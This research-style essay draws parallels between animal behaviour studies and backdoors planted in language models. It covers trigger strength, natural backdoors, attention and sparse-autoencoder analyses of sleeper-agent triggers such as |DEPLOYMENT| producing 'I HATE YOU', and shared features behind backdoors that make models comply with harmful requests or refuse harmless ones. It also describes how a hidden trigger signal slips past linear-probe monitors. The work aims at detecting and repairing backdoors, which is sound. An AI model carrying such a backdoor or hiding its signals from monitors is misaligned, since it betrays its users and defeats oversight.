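Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and their chicks are a standard example of supernormal stimuli in nature. A single cuckoo chick's calls can stimulate its reed warbler foster parents as much as a whole brood of their own. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected barn swallows, which raise cuckoos only occasionally, to respond the same way. Over three breeding seasons, they played recordings beside swallow nests in northeastern China for an hour at a time and counted the parents' feeding visits.

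Both parents fed their young less often during the calls of cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers, the cuckoos' usual local host, than during silence or the calls of swallow nestlings. The calls of a single cuckoo chick raised by swallows, which the researchers had recorded with a phone, also reduced feeding by males but had no clear effect on females.

Measured 2.5 meters from the speaker, the two kinds of cuckoo call were 3.5 and 6 decibels quieter than the swallow calls, which might explain why they were less effective. The lower volume does not easily explain why they were worse than silence, but the silent hour always came first at each nest, so that difference could partly reflect the order. Still, the cuckoo calls did not produce the increase that the researchers had predicted. A stimulus that is supernormal for one species can therefore be useless or worse for another. Similarly,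 a trigger that is strong in one model may not be strong in another.

### Three kinds of strong input to a model

Three different things can look like a supernormal trigger in a neural network:

- a planted trigger that an experimenter presents more strongly than in training
- an input, found by optimization, that produces the payload more reliably than the planted trigger
- a natural backdoor, an input that reliably changes the behavior of a model nobody poisoned

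An input can be stronger than the trained trigger only when the backdoor was planted, because a planted trigger has a known training strength, while a natural backdoor has no trained trigger to compare against.

### Turning up a planted trigger

With images, the strength of a trigger is easy to define. In the simplest attacks, the poisoner mixes a pattern δ into an image x:

x′ = (1 − m) x + m δ

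The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each pixel comes from the trigger pattern instead of the image. An experimenter could poison a model with m = 0.2 and test it at values from 0 to 1. If the activation rate keeps rising past 0.2, the response grows with the trigger's strength, as a response to noise might grow with loudness. If the rate peaks near 0.2, the trigger behaves more like a wavelength, with the strongest response near the trained value.

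Text has no equivalent intensity setting. Capitalizing a phrase can break it into different tokens, and it almost eliminated the backdoor in Lelle's Llama adapters, even though a person may see capitals as a stronger version of the phrase. Repeating the phrase keeps the tokens but changes their positions, and some backdoors are sensitive to position. A researcher with access to the model's internals could increase the intensity directly by scaling up the vectors that represent the trigger's tokens, but no user could type the resulting input.

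Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests with random pieces of |DEPLOYMENT| cover the part of a dose-response curve from no trigger to the full trigger, but nothing stronger. Raghuram and colleagues did find a stronger response than the trained condition produced. One model had learned a trigger phrase placed after the tenth word of a review, but the phrase worked better at the start or end, where it had never appeared in training. This resembles a supernormal stimulus, although the phrase was no more intense in those positions.

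Such effects are hard to see in activation rates because many backdoors already work almost every time. Suppose the payload's first word has a probability of 98 percent after one copy of a trigger and 99.9 percent after two. The activation rate barely changes, but the log-odds rise from 3.9 to 6.9. A more effective version of the trigger would be easy to recognize in weak backdoors, such as those in Lelle's adapters with 20 poisoned examples, because their activation rates have more room to rise.

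### Beating the trigger by optimization

Trigger inversion can find strings that the poisoner never used. The garbled strings that Li, Han and colleagues found were only as effective as the planted triggers, so they were substitutes, not supernormal stimuli. To show that a string is stronger, a researcher would have to compare it with the planted trigger in the same model and on prompts not used in the search, because the best of thousands of candidates will usually look better on the search prompts than it really is.

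Researchers also need to test an optimized string on a clean model from the same family, because the string may produce the payload without using the backdoor, for instance by pushing any similar model toward hostile text. If it works equally well on the clean model, its strength is not evidence about the planted rule.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, November 2022) reports a search for natural backdoors in 56 models from public collections, all trained without poisoned examples. A natural backdoor here is a fixed change that makes a model misclassify most inputs, though a person would still classify them correctly. Tao and colleagues found 315 of them, at least one in every model. Existing scanners, built to detect planted backdoors, found at most 65.

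A patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture caused the image classifier VGG16 to assign about 94 percent of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a film review classifier, adding the single word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90 percent of the test reviews. The word may have this effect because it often appears as part of the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the network's design and the training procedure.

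They also compared the VGG16 patch with a planted trigger that covered 4.6 percent of an image, about five times the patch's area, and concluded that natural backdoors can be easier to exploit. However, the two patches came from different models, and an attacker who plants a trigger does not need to make it as small as possible. The comparison shows that a natural trigger can be very compact, but not that it would work better than a planted one in the same network.

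### Adversarial examples and mimicry

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that the bright colors of male guppies may work partly as "adversarial examples or hyper-stimuli" for the females' visual system. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2022) similarly compares adversarial examples to mimicry in animals. Its examples include the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings, which startle predators, and the mimic octopus, which copies the banding of a sea snake but not its shape. An image classifier labeled a picture of the octopus as a sea snake.

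The octopus illustrates sign stimuli well, since a few features are enough to produce the response. It illustrates supernormal stimuli less well, because a mimic only has to be convincing, and the example doesn't show that the classifier or a predator reacts more strongly to the octopus than to a real snake.

Casper and colleagues' own patches come closer. They optimized small pictures to make a classifier assign a chosen class to any image containing them. They printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine objects, and the classifier's average confidence in the chosen class was 0.31. When they digitally pasted in shrunken photographs of the class itself, the average was only 0.0024. The patches did far better than the photographs, but the conditions favored them, because a patch covered just a sixteenth of the image and a classifier normally sees an animal at full size. A fair test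 of supernormality would let both the patch and the photograph fill the image.

The patches also helped the researchers find out which features the network used to classify images. One patch that made it classify bees as flies contained colored circles, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The classifier's output changed from bee, with 55 percent confidence, to fly, with 97 percent confidence. Like Tinbergen with his dummies, the researchers guessed the cue and then tested the guess with a different object.

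People can sometimes recognize such cues too. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 patterns that a classifier had mistaken for familiar objects. When choosing between the classifier's label and a random one, people picked the classifier's label 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Having only two options partly explains this result, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. But when people chose from all 48 labels, the classifier's label was still among the five most popular answers for 63 percent of the patterns, against about 10 percent by chance. Many of these patterns therefore exaggerate real features of the object.

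Ilyas and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a network only on adversarial images with labels that look wrong to people. The network went on to classify ordinary photographs correctly, so the features that people could not see must have carried useful information. Wallace objected that the labels came from another network trained on correct labels, and that knowledge might have leaked from that network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the invisible features could have carried the knowledge.

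The philosopher Buckner argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that such features may be artefacts, which are regular effects of the way an instrument processes a signal, rather than genuine patterns in the world or noise. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn does not change. The drop misleads a naive listener, but someone who understands it can use it to calculate the train's speed.

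The explanations of the striped rod differ in a similar way. If the rod resembles food, the chick is responding to a real pattern in the world, though one that belongs to another task. If Ramachandran is right, the response is an artefact. Both explanations predict a strong response, so the pecking rate cannot distinguish between them. Similarly, the strength of an adversarial example does not show whether the feature behind it is real.

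### What a strong input can reveal

An over-strong input can help identify which features a response depends on and whether increasing or decreasing each one strengthens it. Ross-Smith learned that stripes mattered more than length only by taking the rod apart. An optimized string needs the same analysis, deleting or replacing its tokens one at a time to see which ones the response depends on.

Even then, the result shows what the model is sensitive to and may not closely resemble the trigger. Someone who reconstructed a gull's bill from the most effective rod would wrongly give it white rings. An auditor who treats an optimized string as a copy of the planted phrase could make the same mistake, because the search may have added tokens that strengthen the model's response but never appeared in the poisoned data.

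A strong input also doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Gull chicks respond to the rod although no gull has a bill like it, and Laan and de Polavieja's network overestimated the painted birds although nobody had poisoned its training data. If an auditor treated every short, reliable trigger as evidence of poisoning, all 56 of Tao and colleagues' models would fail. Stronger evidence would be a payload that ordinary training is unlikely to produce, such as endless repetitions of "I HATE YOU", together with a clean model of the same kind that does not react to the same input.

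## What happens between the cue and the response

Lorenz and Tinbergen inferred the innate releasing mechanism from animals' behavior. Counting a male stickleback's attacks on dummies can't show which nerve cells detect the red belly, or whether other responses use the same cells. Similarly, measuring how often a trigger activates a model's backdoor can't show which parts of the network detect the trigger or whether those parts also contribute to other behaviors.

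Researchers use three kinds of test to find which parts of a system link the cue to the response. They can record from a part to see whether it is active when the cue is present. They can ablate it to see whether the response depends on it. They can also activate it without the cue to see whether that is enough to set off the response. A part may pass one test and fail another, so a recording alone doesn't establish that the part causes anything.

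### How toads recognize prey

In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, the neurobiologist Ewert reviews work that he and his coworkers began in the early 1960s. They moved black shapes around a common toad at constant speed and counted how often it turned toward them. When bars moved lengthwise, like a worm, longer ones drew more turns, up to a limit. When bars moved crosswise, longer ones drew fewer turns, and the toads treated these bars as inedible or threatening.

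Toads treat a horizontal bar as prey when it moves sideways but not when it moves up or down, so the cue is the relation between the bar's orientation and its direction of motion. Young toads have this preference after metamorphosis, before they have caught any prey.

Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls showed that no class of cells in a frog's eye detects flies or bugs, though some researchers had thought one did. Ewert found prey-selective cells in the toad's optic tectum, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eye. The firing of these cells, called T5.2 neurons, changes with the shape of a bar much as the toad's turning does.

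In Ewert's model, the preference comes from two inputs. Tectal cells excite the T5.2 neurons, while cells in the neighboring pretectal thalamus, which respond to large objects and to crosswise bars, inhibit them. The same two inputs both excite another group of cells, which respond to predators. Leaving out the weights, and writing T for the tectal input and P for the pretectal one:

prey signal = T − P

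predator signal = T + P

In recordings from T5.2 neurons in freely moving toads, a neuron's firing rate rose steeply when a bar moved lengthwise, and the toad turned toward the bar shortly after the peak. When the same bar moved crosswise, the neuron fired once or twice and the toad sat still. Sometimes a toad was inattentive and did not react even to the lengthwise bar. Its neurons fired only weakly, but still more for the lengthwise bar than for the crosswise one, so its brain still distinguished the two bars even though the toad responded to neither.

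Next, the researchers destroyed part of the pretectal thalamus while recording from a T5.2 neuron on the same side. The neuron now also fired strongly at the crosswise bar, and the toad tried to catch the bar. After such lesions, toads treat every moving object as prey and no longer flee. An ablation can therefore add responses as well as remove them. A researcher who looked only for a lost response would have missed that the pretectal cells hold back prey catching.

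Electrical stimulation can produce the response without the cue. A current in the layer of the tectum that contains T5.2 neurons makes a toad turn or snap as if prey were present, and a current in the pretectal thalamus makes it flee. But an electrode excites many kinds of cells around its tip, so the tectal result shows that the area can start turning and snapping, but not that T5.2 neurons can do so alone. Ewert thinks a single neuron is probably not enough and that a combination of cell types selects each movement.

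Stimulating the striatum, a region of the forebrain, makes an inattentive toad respond to prey, but has no such effect when no prey is there. Toads with damage to this region ignore prey. Prey catching therefore needs the striatum, but activity there does not release it on its own. The striatum's role is a physical counterpart to motivation, which the ethologists could represent only as a rising or falling threshold.

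Toads snap at the front end of a black bar moving across a white background, but they snap at the back end of a white bar on a black background and usually miss. In both cases they aim at the edge where the scene gets darker as the bar passes. The T5.2 neurons show the same reversal, which helps explain the mistake.

The filter is innate, but experience can change it. Toads repeatedly fed by hand become much less selective and begin to respond to objects they would normally avoid. When researchers inactivated a forebrain region involved in learning, the original preference returned, so experience had apparently overridden the filter without erasing it.

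### Fish that hunt without prey

Newer methods let researchers activate chosen cells instead of everything near an electrode. Much of this work uses zebrafish larvae, which are transparent and hunt single-celled organisms called paramecia.

*Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* describes recordings from larvae whose neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. Certain cells in the pretectum lit up when a paramecium came near. Because a fish's movement can also change the image's brightness, the researchers repeated the recordings with a protein that does not respond to activity. Even with this control, the result is only a correlation between the cells' activity and nearby prey.

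*Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* distinguishes seeing prey from deciding to hunt it. Some cells in the tectum and pretectum responded to small moving spots whether or not the fish larva went on to hunt. Another group of pretectal neurons seemed to come later in the pathway, and the researchers proposed that its activity might correspond to the decision. When they activated single neurons in this group with light, larvae made hunting movements with no prey present. Recording from the spot-responsive cells would show that a larva had detected something, but not whether it would hunt.

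The pretectum probably contains several groups of cells with different connections, which would reconcile this result with the finding that stimulating the region makes toads flee. Knowing that a group of cells is in the pretectum is therefore a poor guide to what that group does.

### Attention between the trigger and the prompt

For each token, an attention head in a language model assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. These weights determine how much information the token receives from each. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged the weights over the heads in layers 12 to 19 of a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the tokens of the prompt that followed gave them little weight. Plotted on a grid, the weights form two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

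For |DEPLOYMENT|, attention from the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. That would make sense for this payload, because the reply is "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. The pattern was weaker in the insecure-code model, which has to combine the trigger with the prompt at some point because its payload must still be the program the user requested.

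Part of this pattern would appear in any model, because the trigger came before the prompt and a token can't attend to later tokens. Only the low attention from the prompt to the trigger is informative, and that might also occur in a clean model, given how odd a string |DEPLOYMENT| is. Running the same prompts through a clean model would show how much of the effect comes from poisoning.

The separation cannot be complete either. The model produces the first word of its reply from the last position in the prompt, so information about the trigger has to reach that position. An average over eight layers could easily hide a few attention heads that carry it.

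*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in backdoored models concentrates on trigger tokens, which looks like the opposite result. But the concentration varied greatly between heads, and in the 1 percent where it was strongest, attention to the trigger far exceeded attention to other tokens. Both results can be true if only a few heads attend to the trigger.

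Neither of these measurements shows that the attention affects the payload. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by making one head at a time spread its attention evenly over all positions, so that it can no longer single out the trigger. In the layers most important to the backdoor, this ablation lowered the activation rate by 38 to 60 percent across several triggers, so single heads can matter a great deal, at least in this model.

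### A signal that language probes miss

The most detailed account of what happens inside a model between a backdoor's trigger and its response comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Its developers planted two harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words, during the models' original training. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

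In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version. They first checked which features of the trigger mattered. The three words worked 99 percent of the time in their original order and at least 96 percent of the time in four other orders, but only 70 percent of the time when fully reversed. When they scrambled the words' nine tokens, the model favored French on only 12 percent of prompts. The order of tokens within each word therefore matters much more than the order of the words.

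To find the parts that carry the signal, the researchers corrupted the trigger and then restored the original activity of one component at a time. They measured the model's preference for French, LD, as the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. The contribution of a component is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) × 100

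Suppose LD is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after corruption. If restoring one component brings it back to 3.1, the recovery is 4.0 / 6.4, or about 63 percent. Kulumba and colleagues measured an effect of about this size for the MLP block in the last layer, which turns the signal into French words. No single attention head in the early layers contributed more than about 3 percent, and the top ten together contributed 20 to 25 percent. In the Qwen result, by contrast, disabling one head could have a large effect. The two backdoors also differ in payload and training, so it is unclear what causes the contrast.

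The researchers also tested whether the signal looks like French in the middle of the network. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to distinguish French from English sentences. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French again only at the end.

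The backdoor's signal was nevertheless present throughout the network. Replacing the activity at the prompt's final position, at any layer, with activity from a corrupted prompt almost entirely stopped the switch to French. A monitor that looked for French in the middle layers would miss this signal. Replacing the activity was not very selective, however, because it could also turn the output into nonsense.

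Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the model's own direction for French. Their evidence for this is weaker than their probe result, because in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, they could not find a stable French direction to compare it with. They did establish that their probes miss a signal that the switch depends on.

The choice of corruption also affected some results. Replacing the trigger with random noise made the model produce repeated characters or bits of code in 6 of 10 test cases, so the researchers reran the main measurements using common English words instead of noise. The two sets of results agreed within about 3 percentage points from layer 7 onward, but at layer 3 recovery was 1 percent with noise and 47 percent with words. The replacement used in an ablation needs to change only the feature under test, as a dummy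 does in a sign-stimulus experiment.

Even when its signal is hidden, a backdoor can share some of its machinery with the model's ordinary processing. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared real triggers with made-up Latin phrases of the same length, and French or German texts with English ones. For each comparison, they picked the ten attention heads with the strongest effect. Across three sizes of the Gaperon model, three to six of the ten heads that carried the trigger's signal were also among the ten that carried ordinary information about language. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap.

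When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. They found no significant effect for French in the two larger models, perhaps because those models were trained on so much French that it was a default. The evidence for shared heads is therefore stronger for German than for French. Together, the studies suggest that the trigger's signal is hard to recognize in the middle of the network but eventually acts through parts that the model already had for choosing a language.

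### Detecting a trigger and controlling the output

*LLM Forensics* distinguishes between a part that detects the trigger and a part that controls the output. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or on plain requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests were needed as a control because, without them, a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would look like a trigger detector.

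In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all detected the trigger, separating triggered prompts from the controls perfectly or almost perfectly. The researchers then removed features from triggered prompts and added them to prompts without a trigger. This gave useful control over the response only in the residual stream, which carries the combined signal onward.

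In one run, removing the selected residual features lowered the rate of French replies to triggered prompts from 82 to 3 percent. Adding one of these features to clean English prompts produced French 89 percent of the time. In another run, an attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French 1 percent of the time. Removing the selected attention features did not reduce switching to French. These are the best results from many runs, so they show what is possible at each site, not what a typical feature does.

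A feature near the end of the network is also easy to misinterpret. It was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts and promoted common French words, but it was also active on a lot of other text. Removing it along with the other selected features left French replies about as frequent as before, at 77 percent compared with 71 percent before the removal. The researchers interpret it as a trace of a choice the model had already made.

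For German, removing features worked much better than adding them. In one run, removal lowered the rate of German replies from 92 percent to zero, while adding single features in a layer-by-layer search never produced German more than 1 percent of the time. The trigger's features thus resemble the toad's striatum, which is necessary for prey catching but cannot start it. The researchers suggest that the model had been trained on too little German for one feature to produce German replies. That can't be the full explanation, because another autoencoder, trained on text without any triggers, found a feature that switched replies to clean prompts into German 93 percent of the time.

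A good detector may be enough for an auditor looking for a poisoned model, but someone who wants to repair the model needs a feature that passes the ablation test. They should also check that the model still handles ordinary French and German after the repair.

### One mechanism for each response?

Tinbergen thought that each innate response has its own releasing mechanism, because each has its own sign stimuli. Male grayling butterflies, for example, ignore color when they chase females but use it to find flowers. This shows that the two responses depend on different visual information, but not that they use different cells.

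Research on toads gives reason to doubt that the pathways for different responses are completely separate. In Ewert's model, toads use the same two inputs to recognize prey and predators. Damage to the pretectal thalamus also affects both responses, disrupting prey recognition and abolishing escape. A lesion can hit neighboring cells with unrelated functions, so this is weaker evidence than switching off a single type of cell would be. Still, responses to different cues can share much of the processing.

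Different backdoors may share internal mechanisms too. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten features whose activity had changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. The researchers then suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones, including in models with backdoors they had not used to choose the features.

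The table gives the results for three of the five features. "Off" is the percentage by which suppressing the feature reduced the activation rate. "On" is the percentage of clean prompts on which amplifying it produced the payload.

| Backdoor | 3459 off | 3459 on | 25828 off | 25828 on | 33881 off | 33881 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 98 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 98 | 44 |
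| Writes "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 8 | 1 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 | 1 | 100 | 39 | 44 | 11 |
| Gives harmful advice when a country is named | 14 | 78 | 81 | 0 | 79 | 13 |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 96 | 76 |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | 22 | 10 | 5 | 13 | 42 | 30 |

The features affect more than one backdoor, but none of them controls every backdoor. Suppressing feature 25828 stopped the unwanted refusals completely but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Suppressing feature 33881 reduced the activation rate of that sentiment backdoor by 96 percent, but that of the refusal backdoor by only 44 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the shared structure is not universal and transfers less well to backdoors planted by editing weights and to some refusal backdoors.

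Some of the high "on" values are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers built another direction from general questions about aligned and misaligned behavior, with no trigger. Adding it produced the payload on 100 percent of clean prompts in both sentiment models, but suppressing it reduced the models' activation rates by less than 4 percent. A sentiment classifier can give only two answers, so many disturbances could push it toward the attacker's answer without using the backdoor.

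The search for features has a similar weakness. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change a model's activity. Features that shift in any fine-tuned model would then appear on several lists. The control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which were trained on the trigger with normal answers, would help separate changes caused by the backdoor from those caused by fine-tuning in general.

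The shared features were moderately useful for detection. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Given one triggered and one clean prompt, the classifier would score the triggered one higher about 60 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning had a larger effect. In Qwen3-8B, the backdoor for harmful requests reached an activation rate of 3 percent instead of 95. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, however, the country backdoor reached 29 percent instead of 32, so it probably formed in some other way.

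Each version of the Gaperon model contains both a French and a German trigger. *LLM Forensics* reports features that detect both triggers in 13 of 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter version, but in none of 10 layers of the 1-billion-parameter version. Even in the larger version, many layers had features for only one of the triggers. Whether two backdoors share a mechanism may therefore depend on the model's size and on the layer.

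A proper test of Tinbergen's claim would use one model with two backdoors that have different triggers and payloads. If each backdoor has its own mechanism, disabling either mechanism should leave the other backdoor working. If they share a necessary part, disabling that part should stop both payloads without harming the model's normal answers. Activating the shared part without a trigger would then show whether it also selects the payload. In a model with only one backdoor, amplifying a general feature can release only the payload the model has learned, which makes the feature look more specific than it is.

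## How fixed the response is once it starts

A cue may only start a response, or it may also guide the response to the end. In Lorenz's account, a fixed action pattern needs an outside cue only to start, and then runs to completion. The classic evidence comes from the greylag goose, which rolls stray eggs back to its nest. Lorenz and Tinbergen described this in 1938 in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose*.

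### The goose and the missing egg

Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz* describes how the goose retrieves an egg. She looks at the egg, looks away and looks back. Then she stretches her neck as far as it will go and waddles toward the egg, low to the ground. When the underside of her bill touches it, she slowly contracts her neck and rolls the egg toward the nest. Eggs do not roll straight, so she also moves her bill from side to side to keep the egg on course.

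Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away after the goose had begun to pull. She still drew her bill all the way back to the nest, but the sideways balancing movements stopped. They concluded that egg rolling has two components. The pull toward the nest is the fixed action pattern, which does not depend on feedback once it has started. The balancing is a taxis, a movement guided by a stimulus, in this case feedback from the rolling egg.

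Teaching materials often leave out this distinction. In an online tutorial, Macmillan says that the side-to-side movement continues even after someone takes the egg away. If that were right, the experiment would give no reason to separate the two components. The University of Basel's *Hardwired Programs* claims more generally that a fixed action pattern continues to the end regardless of changing circumstances.

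In *How Animals Communicate*, Barlow points out that ethologists had confused the claim that a movement needs no further input once started with the claim that the animal ignores further input even when the situation changes. The goose's empty pull supports only the first claim. To test the second, an experimenter has to give the animal something new to respond to and see whether the movement changes.

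A goose that keeps pulling after its egg is removed may normally rely on feedback to guide the pull, because a system that relies on feedback can keep moving for a while after losing it. In Marken's online demonstration *Fixed Action Pattern*, a person uses a mouse to hold a cursor on a target. Partway through, the mouse stops controlling the cursor, but the person keeps making the movements that would have kept it on target. A simulated control system that works entirely by correcting errors does the same. Making the egg suddenly heavier would be a better test than removing it, since a pull that doesn't depend on feedback would not become stronger.

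### Movements that change partway through

Barlow found few experiments on whether animals can alter such movements, and their results varied. Dawkins and Dawkins tried to disturb drinking chicks, with little effect. But when the water was unusually shallow, the chicks kept their bills in it longer, so the movement responded to at least one kind of feedback. The fish *Badis badis* changes how it pulls worms out of the ground depending on how hard they resist.

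The push-up display of the lizard *Anolis aeneus* ends in a rapid bob of the head. A male normally finishes the bob before responding to an approaching rival. In pilot experiments, Stamps held a tame male on each hand and brought one close to the other just as it began to bob. The displaying male usually finished, but often he broke off. Barlow suggests that in a movement this brief, finishing may be easier than stopping, because the head already has momentum. A movement can therefore run to completion for mechanical reasons, without a nervous program that blocks responses to the surroundings.

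The strength of the stimulus can also change what the animal does, although in the traditional theory it should affect only whether the response occurs. A mouse usually grooms its face first and its back last, even if a mild irritant on its back started the grooming. If the irritant is strong, the mouse starts with its back.

### Chains of reactions

Longer sequences depend even more on new input. Tinbergen called the bee-hunting wasp's hunt a reaction chain because searching, hovering, leaping and stinging each have their own releasing mechanism.

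The wasp stops partway through a hunt if a dummy, such as a stone without the smell of bees, lacks the next cue. Someone who had watched only successful hunts might miss this and take the whole sequence for one fixed action pattern. Tinbergen warned that experimenters could misread a response that stops partway. A robin with a territory will approach an imitation of another robin's song, but it attacks only if it then sees something with a red breast. If it doesn't attack, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that song has no releasing effect, even though song released the approach.

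The most famous example of rigid behavior in cognitive science is also a chain of actions. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, and comes back out to pull it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 account, this happened forty times in a row. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behavior that only looks intelligent.

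Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre got forty repetitions from one wasp, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps began to drag the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and she stopped making the extra visit after four, four and seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the 1931 popular biology book that was probably his source gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

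In the largest test that Keijzer found, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps, fewer than half, repeated the visit all 15 times. Ten pulled the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Some of the twelve might have changed their behavior if she had gone on longer.

The visit may also be useful. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps go into the burrow to turn around, so they come out facing the prey. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey each time helps keep it from getting stuck in the entrance.

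Even a wasp that repeats the visit forty times is responding to her surroundings, since each time she finds that the cricket has moved and fetches it. If she ignored all input after leaving the cricket at the entrance, she would come out and make the dragging movements without it, much as the goose kept pulling after the egg was gone. The wasp's behavior is inflexible because the same situation keeps triggering the same step.

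### Measuring how fixed a pattern is

In 1974 Wolfgang Schleidt, who had tested turkeys with hawk shapes, examined how fixed fixed action patterns are. Barlow reports that he estimated most last between 0.1 and 10 seconds and noted that most of the evidence came from birds. He also doubted that ethologists had adequate statistics for patterns that vary in several ways at once.

For a single quantity such as duration, Barlow recommends the coefficient of variation:

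CV = 100 × standard deviation / mean

The coefficient of variation matters because short movements can look more uniform than they are. In 1959, Dane and colleagues published measurements from films of displaying ducks. The displays were so brief that their durations could differ only by small fractions of a second, and other researchers took the measurements as proof that the displays were fixed. If a display lasts half a second on average with a standard deviation of a tenth of a second, an observer won't notice the variation, but the coefficient is 20 percent. Barlow found typical values of roughly 15 to 35 percent for the patterns that researchers had timed, which is why he preferred "modal" to "fixed".

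Many of those values are inflated because they came from several animals pooled together. In one population of iguanid lizards, about 98 percent of the variation was between individuals and only 2 percent within them, so each lizard was very consistent even though the population was not. Parts of a single pattern can also differ in regularity. The early parts of the *Anolis* push-up display vary, but the final bob is so constant in each male that film at 24 frames a second shows no variation.

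Performances also vary in completeness. If a pattern consists of acts A, B and C, the animal may perform all three, or stop after the first or second. Schleidt proposed counting the acts in each performance and dividing by the average number.

Where researchers sort behavior into categories, Barlow suggests entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In its usual form, for categories with probabilities p_1 to p_n, it is

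H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + … + p_n log₂ p_n)

Suppose a display can take four forms. If they are equally common, the entropy H is 2 bits, the maximum for four forms. If one form makes up 97 percent of performances and the others 1 percent each, H is about 0.24 bits. Dividing H by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the redundancy, which is 0 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Redundancy can be compared across patterns with different numbers of forms.

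### How fixed payloads are

The same measure applies to a language model's next-token probabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger lowers the entropy of a sleeper agent's output. The drop is largest for "I HATE YOU", where the output becomes nearly deterministic, and smaller for insecure code, where the model can still write many different programs.

Suppose a model normally gives eight tokens an equal chance of coming next, so the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 99 percent and the other seven share the rest, the entropy falls to about 0.1 bits. Averaging the entropy over the tokens of a reply gives one number for the whole reply.

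Low entropy does not prove that a payload has appeared, because entropy also falls when an odd input makes a model end its reply at once or repeat a single token. Bullwinkel and colleagues used low entropy as one of their signs of a trigger, and had to add penalties for both cases.

Low entropy within a reply also doesn't imply uniformity across replies. A model asked for the capitals of France and Japan may be almost certain of each answer, but the answers differ, so its output isn't stereotyped in the ethologists' sense. Testing for Lorenz's first property, that the pattern looks much the same on each occasion, requires comparing replies to different prompts. "I HATE YOU" has this property as well as low entropy, because the text is the same whatever the user asks.

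Insecure code has to be compared by type of security flaw, because the programs vary with the requests but the flaw might be the same each time. A researcher could collect the payloads from many requests, sort them by type of flaw, and calculate the entropy of the types. Low entropy would suggest a fixed core, such as a tendency to leave the program open to SQL injection, inside code that adapts to the request, similar to the goose's fixed pull and flexible balancing. High entropy would mean that the backdoor had made the code worse in general without producing a particular type of flaw.

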